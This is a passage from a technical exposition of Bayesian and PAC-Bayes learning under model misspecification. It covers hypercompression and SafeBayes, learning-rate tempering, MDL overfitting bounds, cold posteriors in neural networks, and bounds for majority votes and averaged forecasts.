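Unlike outliers, these points lie exactly on the curve, so they are evidence for very small noise. The model assumes the same noise variance at every point, so if the noise is small, the curve must account for the scatter of the other points, and only a complicated curve can do that. In a variation of the experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the noise variance well above its best value, and standard Bayes then worked.

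The posterior's log loss was nevertheless excellent. For a single Gaussian model with noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

so for any fixed σ², the curve with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. But a Bayesian forecast averages the predictions of many models, and the average need not resemble any of them. Here the plausible curves all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore a narrow distribution at zero and a wider one away from it. No single model can do this, and it imitates the true pattern of noise.

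Invented numbers of roughly the right size show how the two losses can differ. If the noisy points have variance 0.05, the best single model has σ² = 0.025. Suppose the averaged forecast is approximately Gaussian, with variance 0.0025 at the easy points. Elsewhere its variance is 0.025 and its centre is wrong by 0.2.

| Forecast | Log loss at (0, 0) | Log loss elsewhere | Average log loss | Average squared error |
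|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Averaged forecast | −2.08 | 0.87 | −0.60 | 0.045 |

Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1. The averaged forecast gains more at the easy points than it loses elsewhere, so it has the lower log loss. But its squared error is 80% higher, because the best model already predicts the easy points perfectly, so a narrower forecast there can't reduce the squared error.

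A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees the good log loss, even for a misspecified model. For i.i.d. data and a prior with enough probability near θ*, the expected total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts exceeds that of θ* by only a small amount. In the main experiment the smallest model containing θ* has six parameters, so the excess is at most about 3 ln n plus a constant. The theorem doesn't limit how much better than θ* the forecasts can be. It is therefore compatible with a posterior that concentrates near θ* and with one that mixes bad models whose average predicts better than θ*.

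Grünwald and van Ommen call the second outcome *hypercompression*, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. It can happen only if some mixture of the model's distributions is closer to the truth than any one of them, a condition they call "bad" misspecification. If no mixture improves on the best single distribution, the misspecification is "benign". A model that contains all mixtures of its distributions can have only benign misspecification. Gaussian regression models don't contain all their mixtures, since a mixture of two Gaussians can have two peaks.

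### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to lower the learning rate η, which gives the data less weight against the prior. *SafeBayes*, an algorithm that Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses η from the data. In the main experiment it tried 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256. For each value it goes through the sample in order:

1. Compute the posterior with that η from the points seen so far.
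2. Find the log loss that each parameter value incurs on the next point, and average these losses under the posterior.
3. Add the result to a running total.

It then picks the η with the lowest total. It differs from ordinary Bayesian forecasting only in the second step, where a Bayesian would average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two models that give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged forecast gives that outcome a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, but the two models' separate losses average 1.20. A mixture of bad models therefore no longer scores well, and η gets a low total only if most of the posterior is on models that predict well individually.

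On the 100 polynomial points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, which counts each point as roughly 0.4 of a point, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach the same squared error as with a correct model, which is about the best one could hope for because half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

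More familiar tuning methods mostly failed on the same data. Choosing η by the marginal likelihood tends to give a value near 1, because hypercompression raises the marginal likelihood. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems when used to choose the number of inputs. Leave-one-out cross-validation found a good η with squared error, but not with the log loss of the averaged forecast.

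The η that SafeBayes produces depends on the order of the data, even when that order carries no information. Grünwald's 2012 convergence theorem assumes a limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ, and Gaussian regression violates this assumption. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final one. The evidence for SafeBayes in regression is therefore mainly experimental.

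### How a Bayesian can reply

One remedy is to improve the model. In the Gaussian example, treating the variance as unknown restores coverage to about 95%. For the regression data, the analyst could let the noise depend on x. For data with outliers, Jewson describes a long tradition of replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution. Improving the model is the best solution when the analyst knows which assumption is wrong, but Jewson warns that a more flexible model can be harder to interpret and slower to compute, and may still be misspecified.

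Checking the model against the data can reveal which assumption is wrong. With 100 measurements and a true variance of 4, the sample variance will be around 21 standard deviations above what a model with variance 1 predicts. The regression model also fails a test that needs no alternative model. If the data came from θ*, the ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood of θ* would average 1 over repeated samples. By Markov's inequality, the ratio would then exceed e^K with probability at most e^(−K). In one simulated run, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the logarithm of the ratio exceeded 30 after about 90 data points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the data came from θ*.

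An analyst with real data doesn't know θ*, so can't run this exact test. In the supplementary material to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest using SafeBayes as a diagnostic, since a chosen η far below 1 is a sign that the model needs changing. A plot would also work here, because it would show fifty points in the same place. Realistic failures with many inputs are harder to see, and an analyst who revises the model after looking at the data has to avoid counting the data twice.

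A Bayesian can also accept the KL-closest parameter as the target, which is reasonable if that parameter answers the question. The KL-closest Gaussian has the true mean whatever the shape of the data, so it suits someone who wants the mean, but not someone who wants the median of a skewed distribution or a typical value when some records are wrong. If 99% of measurements average 5 and a faulty meter records the other 1% as 100, the target is 5.95 however many measurements arrive.

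Accepting the KL-closest parameter as the target doesn't correct the width of the credible interval, and in the regression experiment the posterior stayed away from that target for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen list as an open problem whether credible sets around a KL-closest parameter have any general meaning.

### What a PAC-Bayes bound adds

A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't depend on the likelihood, so it remains valid when the model is misspecified. The regression points are i.i.d., and capping the squared error at 1 bounds the loss, so with a prior fixed in advance the bound covers both the standard posterior and the SafeBayes posterior. It limits the average loss of single predictors drawn from ρ, and bad curves raise that average even when hypercompression occurs.

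At this sample size, however, the bound is too loose to help much. In the main experiment the lowest possible squared error is 0.025, and standard Bayes had about 0.075. With 100 points and δ = 0.05, the kl bound would give an upper limit of 0.12 even for a posterior with an empirical error of 0.025 and a KL divergence of zero. Looseness is less of a problem for the packing house, because it has only nine rules and more data.

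PAC-Bayes also doesn't correct the 67% interval, because it bounds a risk and not the distance to a parameter. In the Gaussian example with squared loss, the risk of an estimate θ is (θ − μ)² + 4, where μ is the true mean. If B is a valid bound on the average risk under ρ, which here would require an assumption about the tails, then the average of (θ − μ)² is at most B − 4. But an analyst who doesn't know the true variance can't subtract the 4, and can conclude only that the average is at most B. B stays close to 4 or above it however large the sample, so the bound places θ within about 2 of the true mean in root-mean-square terms, while 10,000 measurements would justify an interval of ±0.04.

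## How much weight the data should get against the prior

With log loss, Bayes' rule uses a learning rate of η = 1 at every sample size, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds are usually tightest with a smaller η that shrinks as the sample grows.

### The constant left at full weight

If we write η for λ/n in the Catoni bound proved earlier, and allow any loss between a and b, the bound becomes

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(ηn) + η(b−a)²/8

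Germain and colleagues use a looser form of Hoeffding's lemma, which gives η(b−a)²/2 as the last term. At full weight, η = 1, their bound exceeds the empirical risk by at least (b−a)²/2 however large the sample is. The sharper form of the lemma reduces this constant to (b−a)²/8 but doesn't remove it. With η = 1/√n, both terms after r(ρ) shrink in proportion to 1/√n, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

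The best η for a given posterior is √(8K/n)/(b−a), where K is KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ). For rule 6 in the mango example, K is 5.77, so the best η is 0.48 with 200 mangoes and 0.048 with 20,000. The total weight on the data, ηn, rises from 96 to 961, in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so the data still overwhelm the prior eventually.

This constant matters only when even the best hypotheses make mistakes. Catoni's other bound, which Germain and colleagues start from, shows this for a loss between 0 and 1. At η = 1, a posterior with no training errors has a risk of at most 1.58K/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but the bound for a posterior with empirical risk 0.10 never falls below 0.15.

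A loose bound doesn't prove that the posterior predicts badly. Zhu and colleagues show that for noisy classification it sometimes does.

### A rule with an adjustable weight

Zhu and colleagues study a learner that chooses the ρ that minimises

n H(r(ρ)) + λ KL(ρ‖π)

with r(ρ) at most 1/2. H is the *binary entropy*, H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1−p) log₂(1/(1−p)), and the KL divergence is also in bits. Here λ multiplies the divergence, so a larger λ gives the data less weight, the reverse of its role in Catoni's bound.

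If ρ puts all its weight on one rule, both terms are message lengths. Listing which labels the rule gets wrong takes about n H(r) bits, and naming the rule takes log₂(1/π(h)) bits in a code based on the prior. With λ = 1, the learner picks the shortest total description of the labels, which is called *minimum description length* (MDL). Zhu and Srebro analysed this single-rule version in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025), and the 2026 paper extends the results to distributions over rules.

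For the 200 mangoes, rule 6 needs 94 bits for its mistakes and 4 for its name, a total of 98. Rule 5 needs 100 bits for its mistakes and 1 for its name, a total of 101. The learner prefers rule 6 when λ = 1, but prefers rule 5 once λ exceeds about 2.1.

When the learner can choose any distribution, the solution is a Gibbs posterior. Each additional mistake a rule makes divides its weight by [(1−r)/r]^(1/λ), where r is the posterior's own empirical risk. With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, this factor is nine, the same as in the Bayesian posterior that assumes a 10% flip rate.

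Zhu and colleagues prove in general that their rule at λ = 1 gives the same posterior as empirical Bayes with the flip rate estimated from the sample. In the mango example, that estimate is about 10.1%, so the posterior is almost the same as the one calculated at the start.

### How far the error can rise

Suppose some distribution over rules has error L* and a bounded KL divergence from the prior. We would like the learner's error to approach L* or something lower as data accumulate. At λ = 1, Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case it instead approaches

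1 − 2^(−H(L*))

No prior or data distribution leads to a higher limit, and some come arbitrarily close to it. The formula is more complicated for λ above 1. The table gives the worst-case limits.

| λ | Best error 5% | Best error 10% | Best error 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% | 63% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 6% | 11% | 21% |

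If λ is at least 1 and L* is below 50%, the limit is also below 50%, so the learner still does better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues call such overfitting *tempered*. If λ is less than H(L*), the limit can exceed 50%. With no noise, L* = 0 and the limit is 0 for any fixed positive λ. With a little noise, the error can grow by a larger factor the smaller L* is. At λ = 1, a best error of 1% can become 5.4%, and 0.1% can become 0.8%.

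### How a bad rule wins

The lower bound comes from an explicit learning problem. Each label is a fair coin toss, and each input is an infinite sequence of bits. Rule i predicts that the label equals bit i. Bit 0 differs from the label with probability L*, and every other bit differs from it with a higher probability L′. The bits are independent given the label. Rule 0, the good rule, has prior probability 0.1, and the prior probabilities of the bad rules fall slowly, roughly as 1/(i log² i).

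With L* = 10%, L′ = 25% and 1,000 examples, a particular bad rule fits every label with a probability of only about 10⁻¹²⁵. But the list is infinite, so one near position 10¹²⁵ will probably fit them all. Naming that rule takes about 432 bits, and it has no mistakes to list. Naming the good rule takes 3 bits, but listing its roughly 100 mistakes takes another 469. At λ = 1, the learner therefore chooses the bad rule, at 432 bits, over the good one, at 472, and will be wrong on 25% of new examples.

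More data make this worse. With 10,000 examples, the learner has to go much further down the list to find a perfect fit, but the bad rule's advantage grows from 40 bits to about 520. The cost of naming the bad rule grows by log₂(1/(1−L′)) bits per example, and the cost of the good rule's mistakes by H(L*) bits. The bad rule wins in the long run if

log₂(1/(1−L′)) < H(L*)

which is the same as L′ < 1 − 2^(−H(L*)).

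The nine mango rules can't fail this way, because there are too few of them to fit the noise. The result is a worst case over all priors, and particular priors can do much better. Zhu and Srebro cite earlier work by Manoj and Srebro on a prior that gives more weight to rules with short computer programs. With that prior, even a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits the data perfectly (the limit as λ goes to zero) has a limiting error no higher than the one in the λ = 1 row of the table.

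### Why a weight near √n restores learning

With 1,000 examples and λ = 32 (about √1000), the bad rule that fits perfectly scores 32 × 432, or about 13,800, where lower is better. The good rule scores about 575. Bad rules near the start of the list get a smaller penalty from the prior, but they make so many mistakes that each still scores about 800 or more.

For any λ above 1, Zhu and colleagues bound the learner's expected error by L* plus a constant times

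1/λ + λ(KL(ρ*‖π) + log n)/n + √(log³ n / n)

where ρ* is the competitor with error L*, and the constant grows as L* approaches 1/2. The 1/λ term limits the damage from fitting noise. The next term is the cost of favouring rules with high prior probability, and it grows with λ. The two balance when λ is √(n/(KL(ρ*‖π) + log n)), and the excess error then shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. The error still converges to L* or below for any λ that goes to infinity more slowly than n/log n.

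If λ, the weight on the prior, grows faster than the sample size n, the data eventually have almost no effect on the posterior. Suppose a good rule with 10% error has prior probability 0.1 and a bad rule with 40% error has the other 0.9. As n grows, the posterior approaches the prior, and its average error approaches 37%.

### A prior that changes with the sample size

Zhu and colleagues also show that λ has a Bayesian interpretation. Changing λ gives the same posterior as keeping Bayes' rule and estimating the flip rate p under the prior

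P(p) ∝ [(1−p)^λ + pˡ]^(−n/λ), with pˡ standing for p raised to the power λ

At λ = 1 this prior is uniform. When λ is larger, it strongly favours flip rates near 50%. For 200 mangoes and λ = √200, its density at 50% is more than 10⁴⁶ times its density at 10%. The estimated flip rate is then 46%, although the posterior makes mistakes on only 11% of the sample. At such a high flip rate, each mistake reduces a rule's posterior weight very little, so the posterior puts 71% of its weight on rule 5, the growers' favourite.

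For 800 mangoes and λ = √800, the ratio of densities rises above 10¹⁹⁵. This is hard to interpret as a belief, because the rate at which labels flip shouldn't depend on how many mangoes the packing house plans to cut open. But the prior has to depend on the sample size. Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed prior on the flip rate behaves like the uniform one in large samples, so it has the same problem as λ = 1. PAC-Bayes allows priors that depend on the sample size.

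### Does a full Bayesian have the same problem?

A full Bayesian would average over the flip rate instead of estimating it. Zhu and colleagues show that, in large samples, the resulting posterior is nearly proportional to π(h) × 2^(−n H(r(h))), and that the same lower bounds apply. So the error of a rule drawn from this posterior can also approach 18% when the best rule's error is 5%. They haven't proved matching upper bounds for this posterior, or that a growing λ restores learning for it.

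These results concern the error of a single rule drawn from the posterior. In the problem above, the bad rules make independent mistakes, so a vote among many of them could be very accurate. In an earlier paper, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) built a problem in which voting doesn't help, because all the bad rules are right on easy examples and slightly worse than guessing on hard ones. They proved that the error of the Bayesian vote can stay at or above any level below H(L*)/2. For a best error L* of 5%, 10% or 20%, H(L*)/2 is 14%, 23% or 36%. They also proved that the vote's error, averaged over a long sequence of predictions, can't exceed H(L*). For minimum description length, Zhu and Srebro raised the lower bound and supplied the missing upper bound.

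In both constructions, the model is misspecified because it assumes that one rule gives the true label apart from random flips, when the other bits also carry information about the label. If the model were correct, the posterior would eventually settle on the good rule, but this could take many samples. Zhu and Srebro note that for any sample size there are correctly specified problems in which the learner hasn't got close to the best error, L*. They also show that the worst error across such problems has a limit of at most 2L*(1−L*), which is 18% when L* is 10%.

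Grünwald and Langford argue that people use Bayesian classification with wrong models all the time, because they rarely know how the noise arises. This is their reply to a Bayesian who could object that nobody should expect good results from a wrong model. Adding every mixture of the model's distributions wouldn't reliably help, since the mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence may classify worse than the best single rule. They concede that Bayesians don't usually turn yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities in this way. The usual model for decision trees, for example, has a separate noise rate for each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the model much larger.

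The result also depends on the prior having a heavy tail. If the prior probability of rule k falls as 1/k^d, the lower bound drops to H(L*)/(2d). For d = 3 and L* = 10%, the bound is 7.8%, which is below L*, so the argument no longer shows any harm, though it still does when L* is small enough.

### Choosing η from the data

A weight of √n protects against the worst case, but it can waste data when the model is right. Suppose 10,000 measurements have a true mean of 1 and a known variance of 1, and the prior on the mean is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With η = 1, the prior pulls the estimate towards zero by 0.0001. With η = 0.01, which gives the data a weight of √n, the prior pulls the estimate by 0.0099, about as much as the standard error of 0.01, and the credible interval is ten times too wide.

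Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove that this threshold applies more generally. Under regularity conditions, the posterior mean matches the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The posterior still approaches a Gaussian around that estimate as long as η shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

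Statisticians have therefore proposed many ways to choose η from the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four of them. A simple test case is the earlier Gaussian model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Its 95% credible interval has 67% coverage, and setting η = 1/4 brings the coverage to 95%.

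SafeBayes is designed to choose the η that predicts well. With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the sample mean for every η. Lowering η only spreads the posterior out, which raises the total loss that SafeBayes minimises. The method therefore selects η = 1, and the coverage stays at 67%.

Holmes and Walker's 2017 method chooses η so that the expected information gain from one real observation equals the gain that ordinary updating would give if the model were true. They measure the gain by the average squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior. In the Gaussian case, η is 1/2 at best, when the prior is concentrated at the true mean, and closer to 1 for wider priors, so coverage is at most 83%.

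Lyddon and colleagues (2019) choose the data's weight η to match the posterior's spread to that of a *bootstrap*, which recomputes the estimate many times with random weights on the observations. For one parameter, this gives η = V/D, where V is the curvature and D is the slope variance in the sandwich formula. Here η is 1/4.

Syring and Martin (2019) tune η directly for coverage. They resample the data with replacement, compute a credible set from each new sample, and adjust η until 95% of these sets contain the original estimate.

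| Method | Aim | η in the Gaussian example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Updating beliefs under the model | 1 | 67% |
| SafeBayes, flat prior | Prediction | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | Matching information gain | 1/2 to 1 | 67% to 83% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Matching the bootstrap's spread | About 1/4 | About 95% |
| Syring and Martin | Coverage | About 1/4 | About 95% |

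Wu and Martin's simulations fit this pattern. In their Gaussian example, coverage under SafeBayes and under Holmes and Walker's method fell as the misspecification worsened, while the other two methods stayed near 95%. In linear regression with noise that depended strongly on an input, only Syring and Martin's method reached 95%. All four methods did reasonably well when the errors only had heavy tails.

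None of these methods for choosing η worked in a badly misspecified logistic regression, where the model's estimate of the quantity of interest was biased. Changing η mainly changes the posterior's width, so it can't correct a wrong centre. Replacing the likelihood with a loss for the quantity of interest did work when combined with Syring and Martin's method, but that method is slow, and Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it gives the right coverage.

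A single η may not be enough for a model with several parameters. If one parameter needs η = 1/4 and another needs η = 1, no single value gives both marginal posteriors the right width. Jewson describes alternatives that change the shape of the likelihood or replace it, so that the posterior has the full sandwich variance.

Good forecasts and good coverage can also require very different values of η. In the Gaussian example with a flat prior, the variance of the forecast for a new measurement is about 1 + 1/(ηn). Matching the true variance of 4 requires ηn to be about 1/3, so the whole sample counts as a third of one measurement. The credible interval for the mean is then about ±3.4, however large n is.

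Ray and colleagues observed this behaviour in simulated regressions with 100 to 5,000 points. Their model left out a relevant input, so the noise was larger than the model assumed. When they chose η by how well the averaged forecast predicted each point from the others, η fell roughly as 1/n. With SafeBayes and cross-validation using squared error, η settled near constant values. Some methods, such as testing on a held-out part of the data, gave an infinite η in a fixed share of the simulations. An infinite η puts all the weight on the maximum likelihood estimate.

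Forecasts often contain little information about the learning rate η. With 100 measurements, the forecast variance is 1.01 for η = 1 and 1.04 for η = 1/4, even though the credible interval is twice as wide for η = 1/4. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed choosing η with a *posterior predictive check*, which tests whether the data look typical of data simulated from the posterior. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard Gaussian linear model this check can't distinguish between learning rates at any sample size.

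### When more weight on the data helps

Experiments with neural networks have often favoured an η above 1. Researchers in this area usually describe the weight with a *temperature* T and use the distribution

p_T(θ) ∝ [likelihood × prior]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and T < 1 gives a *cold posterior*. At T = 0.1, each example counts ten times. The power 1/T also applies to the prior, so a Gaussian prior's variance shrinks to a tenth of its original value.

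*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) used careful simulation methods to sample from network posteriors. The resulting predictions were consistently worse than those of simpler methods, including a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures far below 1 considerably improved the predictions of a 20-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Priors Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on small video games, although those agents also rely on their uncertainty.

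Cold posteriors may help because the model assumes too much noise in the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors for networks treat labels as much less reliable than they are in curated collections such as CIFAR-10. Relabelling those photographs would mostly produce the same labels, and a cold posterior reflects this better. In Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting curves, cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 gives exactly the same result as dividing both the prior variance and the assumed noise variance by ten.

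This is the Gaussian example in reverse. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 0.25, the credible interval is twice as wide as it should be, and the correct learning rate is 4. So whether η should be above or below 1 depends partly on whether the model overstates or understates the noise.

Cold posteriors don't contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, because those results describe worst cases. The harm in those cases is greatest when labels are noisy. If the best error is 0.1%, the worst-case limiting error is only 7.6% even at λ = 0.1. The comparison is rough because the network experiments used log loss and a different learning rule.

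*Data augmentation*, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training photographs, is another possible cause. If a photograph and all its copies count as one example, the likelihood may understate how much evidence they provide. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the effect largely to augmentation and finds that cold posteriors are unnecessary for near-optimal performance and can make performance worse. But augmentation doesn't seem to explain the effect fully, since Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that it can persist when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.

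The approximations used to compute the posterior can also cause the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested several approximate methods on three image collections without augmentation, using four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The effect depended heavily on the method and little on the shape of the prior. It was pronounced for *mean-field* methods, which replace the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight, and varied for the Laplace approximation. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding by Odgers and others that mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions, which cooling offsets.

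They recommend choosing the method and tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple priors. Their experiments don't rule out the prior as a cause, because they compared different families of priors but kept the settings within each family fixed. In earlier work with more exact sampling, Fortuin and others found that priors better suited to a network's structure changed the strength of the effect.

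## Drawing one predictor or averaging them all

Given the same posterior, a Bayesian learner usually averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, while a PAC-Bayes learner usually draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior for each prediction. A standard PAC-Bayes bound covers the random draw, so it limits the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' separate losses. The loss of the averaged prediction can be much lower than this average loss, or in some cases higher.

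### Averaging under log loss

Let p(x|θ) be the probability that hypothesis θ gives to an outcome x, and let p̄(x) be the average of these probabilities under the posterior ρ. A hypothesis drawn from ρ has an average log loss of E_ρ[−ln p(x|θ)], while the averaged forecast p̄ has a log loss of −ln p̄(x).

Under log loss, averaging never does harm. For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1. Take u = p(x|θ)/p̄(x), whose average under ρ is 1. The average of ln u is then at most 0, which gives

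−ln p̄(x) ≤ E_ρ[−ln p(x|θ)]

This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, and the difference between the two sides is the *Jensen gap*. The gap is zero only if all the hypotheses with posterior weight give x the same probability. In the earlier example, where two equally weighted models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same outcome, the two losses are 1.20 and 0.69, so the gap is 0.51.

A PAC-Bayes bound on the log loss of drawn hypotheses therefore also holds for the Bayesian forecast. It may be loose because it does not account for disagreement among the hypotheses.

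### Majority votes

In yes-or-no classification, the usual way to average is a *majority vote*, which gives the answer with more posterior weight. Its error rate can be higher than the posterior-weighted average error rate of the individual rules, but never more than twice as high. Let W be the share of posterior weight on rules that misclassify a given example. The average of W over examples is R(ρ), the risk of a rule drawn from the posterior. The vote can err only when W is at least 1/2, which has probability at most 2R(ρ) by Markov's inequality.

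*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) compares this factor-two bound with others that use more information. The second-order bound is 4E[W²], where E[W²] is the probability that two independently drawn rules both err. The C-bound uses R(ρ) and d, the probability that two such rules disagree. It equals 1 − (1−2R(ρ))²/(1−2d) when R(ρ) is below 1/2.

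Suppose three voters have equal weight and each is wrong on 20% of examples. The results depend on how their mistakes overlap.

| Pattern of mistakes | Error of the vote | Factor-two bound | Second-order bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one voter wrong | 0% | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Always exactly two voters wrong together | 30% | 40% | 53% | 51% |
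| All three wrong together | 20% | 40% | 80% | 64% |

As Bastian and colleagues explain, the C-bound is the tightest of the three if two drawn rules disagree at least as often as one drawn rule errs. Otherwise, the factor-two bound is the tightest. The table uses true risks, so a certificate computed from a sample would also need a PAC-Bayes margin.

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an exact relation. If a is the average of W where the vote is right and b is its average where the vote is wrong, then

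R(vote) = (R(ρ) − a)/(b − a)

Since a is at least 0 and b is at least 1/2, the worst case is again a factor of two. But with three equally weighted voters, a wrong majority has at least 2/3 of the weight, so the factor falls to 1.5. The worst case is then 30%, which the third row of the table reaches. For unequal weights, the factor depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups.

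In the mango problem, a vote among cut-off rules is always another cut-off rule. With a 10% flip rate, the Bayesian posterior's vote is rule 6. Doubling that posterior's bound of 0.262 gives a bound of 0.524 for the vote, which is useless. Because rule 6 has about 83% of the weight, Leblanc and Germain's argument lowers this to 0.317, but McAllester's bound for rule 6 alone is lower still, at 0.267.

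On twelve datasets, Leblanc and Germain's bound was at least as tight as those of five other methods, and on several it was about half the next best. They adjust the weights after training so that the weights cannot split evenly. However, the classifier with the tightest bound was sometimes a poor one. On MNIST, their vote had a bound of 23.6% and a test error of 22.6%, while another method's vote had a looser bound of 35.8% but a test error of only 4.3%.

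Bastian and colleagues avoid the conversion from voters to vote altogether. They put a prior P and a posterior Q on the set of voting weights, draw one set of weights w from Q, and keep it for all future predictions. With probability at least 1−δ over both the sample and this draw,

kl(r(vote)‖R(vote)) ≤ [ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

The log ratio at the drawn w replaces the KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over all possible w. But the guarantee covers only one draw from a posterior produced by an algorithm chosen in advance. A learner who redraws until the vote looks good has to correct for the number of attempts.

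In their experiments on MNIST, this bound was 16.0%, compared with 47.2% for the factor-two method and 15.9% for a method that redraws the weights for every prediction. The 16.0% bounds the average risk of two votes, each with voters trained on the other half of the data. Again, a classifier with a tight bound could still be poor. On an income-prediction dataset, the single vote had a bound of 26.8%, but its test error was 24.07% in all ten runs, which suggests that it always gave the same answer. A method with a looser bound of 41.0% had an error of 16.2%.

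### A posterior between two peaks

With log loss, the standard bound is valid for the averaged forecast, but minimising the bound can lead to a bad posterior. Suppose the model is N(θ, 1), a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the data are an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). The expected log loss of a single θ is 3.42 + θ²/2, so θ = 0 is the best single value and the closest to the data distribution in KL divergence.

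| Posterior | Average log loss of a drawn θ | Log loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 | 5.42 | 2.22 |
| Half on θ = −2, half on θ = 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

Averaging over the last posterior reproduces the true distribution exactly, so no forecast can do better than 2.05. A single θ drawn from that posterior does badly because each value is wrong for half the data.

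The Bayesian posterior concentrates at θ = 0. After 100 observations its standard deviation is about 0.1, and averaging over it lowers the log loss only from 3.42 to about 3.40. Minimising the standard PAC-Bayes bound also produces a distribution that concentrates at zero. The bound's data term is the average loss of a randomly drawn θ, so any spread around zero increases it, and the KL term matters less as data accumulate. A smaller learning rate η only delays this concentration, as long as the total weight on the data, ηn, keeps growing.

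Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proves that minimising the average loss of randomly drawn hypotheses gives the best averaged forecast only if no average of hypotheses predicts better than the best single one. This condition holds when the model is correct. It also holds for a single coin toss if the model allows every bias, because averaging the forecasts of several coins gives the same forecast as one coin with their average bias.

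Masegosa criticises SafeBayes for trying to concentrate the posterior on the best single model, because he considers such concentration the main cause of poor forecasts under misspecification. Grünwald and van Ommen had good reason to want it, since in their regression problem the averaged forecast had a higher squared error than the best single curve, despite a lower log loss. Concentration helps when the goal is to find that curve, though it can worsen probability forecasts for new data.

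### Crediting disagreement

Masegosa replaces Jensen's inequality with a sharper one that subtracts a variance term:

log loss of the averaged forecast ≤ average log loss of a drawn θ − V(ρ)

V(ρ) is the expected value, over new data x, of

Var_ρ[p(x|θ)] / (2 × max_θ p(x|θ)²)

The variance measures how much the hypotheses disagree about x. The maximum has to be finite, so a Gaussian model needs a lower limit on its noise variance. Masegosa proves a PAC-Bayes bound in which the learner can estimate V from the sample. That bound contains an unknown constant, so it gives no numerical certificate. But the constant doesn't depend on ρ, so a learner can still minimise the rest.

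For the two models with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the correction is 0.10 if no other hypothesis gives the outcome a probability above 0.9. A tighter version gives 0.21, and the true gap is 0.51.

The correction is too small to help in the Gaussian example. A variable between 0 and M has a variance of at most M²/4, so V is at most 1/8. For the posterior split between −2 and 2, the correction is about 0.07, although averaging improves the loss by 3.37. For every posterior in this example, V is smaller than the extra loss from spreading out, so the sharper inequality still favours putting all the weight on θ = 0. The tighter version gives the split posterior a correction of less than a third of a nat (the unit of natural-log loss), so it still ranks below θ = 0.

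The method did better in Masegosa's experiments with small neural networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding the correction generally improved the log loss on new data, but none of the methods using a Gaussian posterior classified CIFAR-10 images better than a single network. Ensembles showed the clearest gains. All the networks in an ensemble started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the variance term could make them differ.

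### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, close the gap by drawing m hypotheses and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The learner minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ E[ln((1/m) Σⱼ p(xᵢ|θⱼ))] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn)

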